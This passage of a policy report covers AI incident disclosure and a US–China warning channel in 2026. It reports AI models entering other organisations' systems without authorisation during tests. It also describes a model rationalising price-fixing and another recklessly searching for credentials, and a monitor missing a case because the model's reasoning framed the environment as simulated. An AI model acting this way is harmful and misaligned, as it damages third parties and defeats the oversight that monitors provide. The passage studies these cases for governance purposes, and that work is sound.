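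Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. A government body was the first to report another case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in one of the institute's own tests. The test gave the model internet access by design.

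In their July statements, OpenAI and Anthropic listed victims, business partners and software suppliers among those they had notified, but no government. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister asking what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to an October hearing. Its proposed questions included whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

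### How the explanations changed

A government that receives an incident notice will want to know why the model acted as it did. In July, Anthropic considered the three cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values or judgement, because the models had reasoned that they were in a simulation. On 9 September, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

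In the meantime, Anthropic's researchers had rerun the worst case, which involved Mythos 5, from various points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. These edits made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless.

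The July account of what had happened to the victims needed much less correction than the account of why it had happened. In a crisis, a lab could therefore immediately report which systems were affected and what it had done to stop the model, and label any explanation of the model's behaviour as provisional. A rival that received a confident explanation in July and a different one in September might suspect the company of lying, even if its staff had only known less in July.

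Automated monitoring has the same weakness. Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts and found that these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which can block a model's actions as they happen, reliably caught this type of behaviour.

Disclosure can also carry legal risk. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had little choice about admitting its role, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. Anthropic chose to disclose incidents at two organisations that had noticed nothing, but a company that sees a competitor sued has a reason to stay quiet.

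### System cards and the Hiroshima framework

System cards had given some warning of these failures. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and that another model had recklessly searched for users' credentials. A foreign official who knew of those cases would have had more reason to believe Anthropic's later claim of a malfunction (see the discussion of credible disclosure above).

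The cards did not show how serious the behaviour could become. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not learned this from its own pre-release tests either, because it had never set a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Foreign evaluators could in principle repeat such a test, but they would need access to the models without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers.

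Developers decide what a system card contains, but companies that participate in the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework all answer the same questions. The framework grew out of a process that the G7 governments began in 2023. Companies describe how they identify risks, secure their systems and manage incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers, so officials in China can read them as easily as officials in G7 countries. Officials can learn how a company says it handles incidents, but the answers don't alert them when one occurs.

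Paula Goldman, who is responsible for the ethical use of technology at the software company Salesforce, makes the business case for the framework in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026). She argues that differences between national rules are a main obstacle to responsible use of AI, and that companies need a common language. Salesforce was one of the first contributors and helped with the second version, which covers more of the businesses between a model's developer and its users. The wider coverage could help with CBMs, because the firm that runs an AI agent may hold logs that the developer never sees.

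Salesforce sells AI agents and gains if a single report reassures customers in many countries. It therefore has a reason to keep reporting on its procedures in ordinary times, but little reason to report an embarrassing failure that would worry those customers. The framework is voluntary, so a government could not use it to demand an answer during a crisis.

### Exchanges between companies

Labs can share information with one another that they would not publish. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This agreement resembles the informal meetings between labs that participants in the 2023 workshop had suggested.

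The forum's members are all American companies, and their exchanges are confidential, so a foreign government can see that the forum exists but not what its members share. The forum may prevent accidents that would have alarmed another country, but outsiders cannot tell how often. Its main value for a CBM may be the rules its members have had to agree on for what to exchange and how to protect it. Governments could borrow those rules without joining the exchange.

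Labs also share information about people who misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cases of biological misuse. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", so it decided which authorities heard about which case. If a terrorist group in one country used Claude to plan an attack on another, Anthropic would decide whether to tell the threatened government.

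### Deadlines in American state law

Some American states have begun to replace company discretion with legal duties. California's SB 53, with the 15-day and 24-hour deadlines described above, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

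These laws are more dependable than voluntary disclosure, but they serve the states that passed them. In California, the reports go to the state's emergency services office, which must publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027. A foreign government could read the summary, but only months after a crisis had ended. To learn anything sooner, it would need an arrangement with the US federal government, which would in turn need one with the states.

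The deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident, so under a 72-hour rule Anthropic would not have had to report its January case until August, when its staff found it. A strict deadline may discourage searching, since a company that never looks through old transcripts has nothing to report from them. It is also unclear whether the summer break-ins would count. California's definition concerns death, injury, catastrophe and certain kinds of deception by a model, and none of the published accounts describes anyone being hurt.

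### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far concerned the pace of research, which a rival government might most want to know. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

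METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. It had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

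This kind of secrecy is hard to avoid because the evidence is dual-use. To prove that its research has accelerated, a lab has to show which methods produced gains, how large the gains were and which obstacles remain. A competitor could use the same facts to copy the successful methods and skip the failed ones. Chemical inspectors can do their work without learning how a product is made, but proof that AI research has accelerated reveals much of how the lab did it.

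The evidence Anthropic left in the report cannot settle the matter for a sceptical reader. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. A foreign analyst who distrusted METR could pick a low figure and conclude that little had changed, while one who feared the worst could pick a high one.

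Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

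However, METR was willing to contradict Anthropic, its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Earlier METR projects involved fewer redactions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they used internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.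 These projects are consistent with the idea that companies withhold most when an examiner gets close to their research methods, but they differed in subject as well as access, so they do not prove that deeper access leads to more redactions.

Anthropic defends the arrangement as a substitute for full publication. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he urged the US Congress to ask for the complete version.

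On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence. He gave the company until 11 December.

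Britain is a close ally of the United States and has better access than almost any other foreign country. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said that the AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before release. If Anthropic will not show the evidence to a British committee, it is very unlikely to share it with Chinese officials.

The same obstacle matters less for incidents. Anthropic published the transcript of its most serious case with light redactions, and said in July that it was withholding the others to protect the victims. It also signed an agreement that lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. A record of what one model did on one network reveals little about how to train a better model, so a company risks little by letting an examiner describe it. Confidence-building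 measures that depend on incident evidence are therefore more realistic than those that depend on proof of how fast a lab is advancing.

Even an examiner with full access needs a specific claim to check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a personal capacity that discussion of verification had got ahead of the science. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An incident notice avoids part of this problem if it makes a narrow claim, for example that a particular model entered a particular network on a particular day.

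### Pledges at the White House and Dumfries House

After the summer's incidents, governments sought promises from the companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Duball, the companies promised controls to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, staff with the power to stop models from hacking other systems, outside evaluations, and an independent board committee to review progress.

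LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that companies are to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing them, and nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

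A foreign government will be able to see whether each company has named an evaluator by January, but its access to the evaluator's findings will depend on terms like those between METR and Anthropic. The pledge may also get credit for arrangements that companies had already made. For example, METR's staff had been working inside Anthropic for seven weeks when the chief executives met the president.

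The Dumfries House Principles are broader and less specific. King Charles III invited companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland in autumn 2026, and about two months of negotiation followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. Signatories of the ten principles include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

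The companies undertake to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse says it is unclear how binding the principles are. A foreign government would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to be honest by design, because the phrase sets no date, threshold or recipient for information. The drafting process is more relevant to CBMs than the text. A non-profit with no product to sell got competing companies to agree on wording within about two months, although the king acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

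### Are voluntary pledges enough?

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argued against relying on pledges two weeks before the White House meeting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* welcomes the companies' first steps but objects that, in many cases, labs had paid the organisations that reviewed them and had hired away the reviewers' staff with better pay. Nguyen wants companies to disclose the terms of these relationships and to fund evaluators through an independent grant-maker. He expects that neither the public nor US allies will see the system as legitimate without independent funding and guaranteed access.

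He also wants Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation, in which the industry would work under rules that an official body could enforce. The organisation would certify evaluators, set standards and respond to incidents. The White House pledge provides for outside evaluation but does not create such an organisation. Nguyen's criticism of redactions was also timely. He reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised reviewers freedom from editorial control, with only limited redactions. Two months later METR could state its conclusions freely but could not publish most of its best evidence.

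Company leaders defend the pledges mainly as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the commitments were "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. Speed also counts in the companies' favour, since six firms agreed to appoint evaluators within about three months while Congress remained at an impasse over AI legislation.

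At least one company regards pledges as insufficient. In its letter to the British committee, Anthropic notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for AI safety laws, and describes its own voluntary measures as steps towards them. Such a company may want legislation partly because it pays for safeguards that its competitors can skip.

Both sides of this debate overlook a problem for CBMs. An American regulator with strong powers would make American disclosures more reliable, but China would still have to trust the American government to pass them on. Voluntary commitments can cross borders more easily, because companies from different countries can sign the same text without a treaty. But these commitments are weakest in a crisis, when a company's lawyers, customers and government may all want it to say nothing.

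### Chinese labs and military systems

All the developers that disclosed break-ins in the summer of 2026 were American. Chinese labs may have had no similar accidents, may have missed them or may have kept them quiet, and an American official cannot tell which. The White House signatories and the named signatories at Dumfries House were also all American. The Concordia findings on Chinese safety tests suggest that publication by Chinese developers is uneven even for ordinary releases.

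Openness on one side can cause misunderstanding. A Chinese reader of the 2026 disclosures could conclude that American models are unusually dangerous, when American companies may only have searched harder for incidents. Governments that exchange incident reports could reduce this problem by also stating how many records each lab searched and how, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts.

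The disclosures are even less informative about armed forces. The break-ins happened during tests by the labs, their partners and a government institute. The records Anthropic listed in its wider search came from testing, training and related internal work, and the company mentioned no military customer. Labs also see little of what their models do on classified networks.

A rival can still draw some conclusions about military systems from civilian incidents. If a commercial model ignores signs that its target is real, a military system built on the same model may too. That knowledge could help the rival confuse the system, so defence ministries that buy commercial models have a reason to ask their suppliers to publish less.

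## Case study: the US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They announced it about a week after it was proposed. In the same week, the heads of two American AI labs asked the UN Security Council for something similar. By early December neither government had said much about how the channel would work, and nothing published so far shows that those two labs or any others helped to design it.

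### From New York to the White House

The proposal came out of trade talks in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng to prepare for President Xi's visit to Washington. They met in the offices of the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers.

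The Chinese side described the AI talks as part of wider economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry later called them the countries' first dialogue on AI. However, American and Chinese officials had already held formal AI talks in Geneva in May 2024.

Trade officials already meet often, and both governments want those meetings to continue, which may help the channel survive a quarrel. But these officials do not run military AI systems, and they also handle tariffs and chips, so a trade dispute could interrupt the warnings. At the summit the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a military AI system failed, officials could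 use either channel. Unless the governments agree in advance which to use first, the staff of each channel might assume the other had already sent the warning.

President Trump's public remarks gave little hint of an agreement. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail. Roytburg sees a gap between these statements and Bessent's diplomacy, but it is narrower than it looks because a warning channel does not limit what American companies may build.

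### What the two governments announced

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese statement followed on Saturday. The table compares the American wording with the Chinese wording in Lonergan and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
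| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on AI |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same, and to prevent misuse and abuse together |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November |
| Warnings | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese statements still refer to AI. The difference is harmless if both governments mean all AI. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and an official who read the American text that way could conclude that the channel covers nothing in use today. That reading would exclude ordinary faults that could start a crisis, such as an error in a drone's image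 recognition.

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the channel as one that would let either country promptly warn the other of serious incidents "involving its models".

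China may not have agreed to all of this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September summit did not list testing or human authority as areas of work. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of Bessent's speech, mentions the dialogue but not the tests or the channel. Officials would need the labs most for testing, so the labs may have little to contribute if only the United States wants it.

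### The Security Council meeting

France convened a Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September, the day Xi arrived in the United States. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed badly (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He asked for common standards on testing, misuse and loss of control, in addition to the step-by-step agreements described above, which would end in a global alert system.

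Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted shared incident reporting and warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more worried that a few companies and countries would control AI. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, set the goal of AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". That is a higher standard than either government adopted in its September statement, because "demonstrably" implies evidence that others can examine.

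Governments disagreed about the labs' requests. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the executives that the world could not leave it to them to prevent a disaster. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure".

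Pakistan's foreign minister also wanted humans to keep control, but said that safety measures must not deny countries technology. A warning line between Washington and Beijing would not deny anyone technology, but the exchange on testing might, if the two governments agreed on a standard and then refused to buy or host models that had not met it. Developers elsewhere would then have to follow rules their governments had no part in writing.

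The day before, the leaders or ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission had asked for more, in a statement summarised in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026). They called for mandatory tests before companies release advanced models, involving outside experts with enough access to assess the risks. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents and help every region get access to trusted evaluators. They asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Norway and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

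| Proposal | Who would take part | Incidents | Testing | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | All countries | Global alert system, as the last step | Common standards | Before the alert system |
| The 21 countries and the Commission | UN members | Shared reports of serious incidents | Mandatory before release | Possibly by a new body |
| US–China channel | Two governments | Warnings to each other | Exchange of good practice, according to Bessent | None announced |

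The US and China began with an alert system, which Amodei put last. Starting there is easier for rivals because a government can send a warning without first letting anyone inspect its models, but the recipient has less reason to believe the warning.

### Influence or coincidence?

The channel resembles what Altman and Amodei asked for, but the speeches cannot have prompted the American proposal, because Bessent made it at least three days earlier. The speeches might have encouraged the two presidents to approve it, but no public evidence shows this, and Trump's post the next morning suggests he was not inclined to take the labs' advice.

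A shared cause is more likely, since the break-ins by AI models that summer gave officials and executives the same reason to want faster warnings. Horowitz and Scharre had already suggested a hotline for incidents with autonomous systems in 2021, and the 2023 workshop had proposed both crisis lines and incident sharing. American officials may have taken the idea from such papers or from private conversations with labs. Showing that they did would require evidence such as a Treasury memo from before 19 September that cited one of these papers or conversations.

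Similar wording is also weak evidence of influence. On 24 September Xi said that AI development should always remain "under human control", which Roytburg describes as nearly echoing speakers at the Security Council the day before. But China had already accepted similar words about nuclear weapons in its 2024 statement with the United States, so Xi did not need to borrow them from Bengio or anyone else in New York.

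Outside experts have had a more visible role since the summit. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers an October discussion at the Brookings Institution about how the new dialogue could work. Brookings staff can put suggestions to well-connected people in both countries through their own dialogue with Tsinghua University. It is not publicly known whether either government has adopted any of these suggestions.

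### How an alert might travel

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The government of Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. A similar accident in China would be more dangerous because the Chinese government might suspect one.

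Suppose an American lab is testing a model one Friday in December, and the model enters a Chinese provincial health agency's server. The times in the table are invented.

| San Francisco | Beijing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 4 p.m. | Saturday, 8 a.m. | A monitor flags unexpected traffic, and engineers stop the model |
| Friday, 8 p.m. | Saturday, noon | The engineers trace the traffic to the Chinese agency |
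| Friday, 10 p.m. | Saturday, 2 p.m. | The lab telephones a federal official |
| Saturday, 2 a.m. | Saturday, 6 p.m. | American officials decide to send a warning and agree on its text |
| Saturday, 3 a.m. | Saturday, 7 p.m. | The warning reaches Beijing |

Eleven hours would be fast, given that OpenAI needed nine days in July to connect its own tests with the break-in at Hugging Face. Even at that speed, the Chinese agency might find the intruder on Saturday morning, and officials in Beijing could spend the day deciding whether the United States had attacked a hospital system. What happens after the lab's own investigation depends on decisions that the public documents leave open.

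Neither government's statement requires a company to tell anyone about an incident. If the incident qualified under California's law and nobody's life was at risk, the company would have 15 days to report it to a state office. The company would also have to guess which federal official to call, because the Treasury negotiated the channel but other agencies know more about foreign networks.

The lab also has to decide whether to contact the health agency directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their victims in the summer. If it contacted the agency on Friday evening, Beijing would probably hear from the agency first, and Washington's official warning might look like an excuse from a government that had been caught. If the lab waited for Washington, the agency would have less time to protect its server. A simple rule could be to notify both at once, but the arrangement would have to include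 it.

Bessent referred to "serious incidents", but Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would count. This incident caused no known harm, so one official might dismiss it while another might consider it serious because it was an intrusion into a foreign government's network. The phrase "its models" is also unclear. If a criminal group in a third country downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack an American bank, Beijing could reasonably say that the model was no longer its own.

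The two governments may also disagree about what is dangerous. Lonergan notes that China considers AI's risks to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials might therefore expect a warning if an American chatbot began to spread political material in China, but American officials would probably regard that material as free speech. Drawing up an agreed list of examples would reveal such differences before a crisis.

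The American officials who draft the warning must decide whether to name the lab and describe the flaw that let the model in. Describing the flaw would help the agency repair its server. It would also show Beijing how well the model could hack, and US intelligence officials might prefer to keep a previously unknown flaw secret for their own use. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests that cooperation could start with limited technical information that leaves out sensitive details. The first warning might only identify the affected server, give the times of the intrusion and say that the lab had stopped the model.

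No public document says who would send or receive a warning through the channel. If one arrived in Beijing on a Saturday evening, someone on duty would have to be able to read it, judge its importance and reach a senior official. Trade ministries do not usually keep such a person on duty. An engineer from the lab could answer technical questions faster than a diplomat, but Chinese officials might refuse to speak to an American company's employee, and the company's lawyers might not allow the conversation.

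If the United States sent a warning, China might acknowledge it, ask for the lab's logs or say nothing. Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could misread a technical event as an attack. The sender also needs a way to correct earlier messages. Anthropic withdrew part of its explanation of the summer's incidents after about six weeks, and a similar correction from Washington would look suspicious if it had not told Beijing to expect one. The governments could agree, for example, to acknowledge every warning within an hour and to send a second message a day later, even if the cause was still unknown.

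If a Chinese lab's model had entered an American hospital's network, information might reach Beijing quickly, because Chinese authorities have more power to make a lab report to them than American authorities do. But American officials would then have to judge an account that the lab could not freely contradict.

### Assessments by Lonergan and the Institute for Security and Technology

Lonergan regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures and argues that they should not be judged as arms control. They have no enforcement or verification, and they would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power between the two countries.

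Lonergan sees both governments as torn between competing on AI and being cautious about it. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Yet both worry about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons, and China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation. Lonergan thinks the Cold War can help in judging the channel's prospects, but that today's rivalry and the nature of AI bring new difficulties and opportunities.

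Her standard is fair, and the lack of verification is less damaging than it seems, because the recipient of a warning can sometimes check part of it alone. In the example, the health agency could use its own logs to check whether the intrusion stopped when the American message said it had. It could not tell from the logs whether someone had ordered the intrusion, so the channel would be better at conveying what happened than at proving innocence.

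The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, put more weight on regular contact. Kelly and colleagues wrote on its blog that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. They also wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its fact sheet a few hours later, which made that description partly out of date, though a few lines in two separate statements are still less than a signed agreement. The institute has a project on crisis communication systems, so it has both experience with the subject and a stake in it.

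China refused the American call during the 2023 balloon crisis even though the two countries already had a working line, which supports the institute's emphasis. Officials who have discussed tests and minor faults for a year might find it easier to answer an alarming message. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to stabilize relations. But Beijing has often suspended such contacts during disputes, and new disputes keep arising. By November, new American restrictions on AI chips were already testing the improvement in relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

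### Did the November round take place?

With less than two weeks of November left, the governments had still not announced a date for the next round of the dialogue. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

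Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to reading a report afterwards. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator, so its account needs confirmation from a stronger source.

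By 5 December there appeared to be no public report of a separate dialogue round, or of any AI company attending one. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, was present at the Trump–Xi summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September. This shows that an executive can be present at a summit, but Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Huang could not have told Chinese officials what another company's model had done. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
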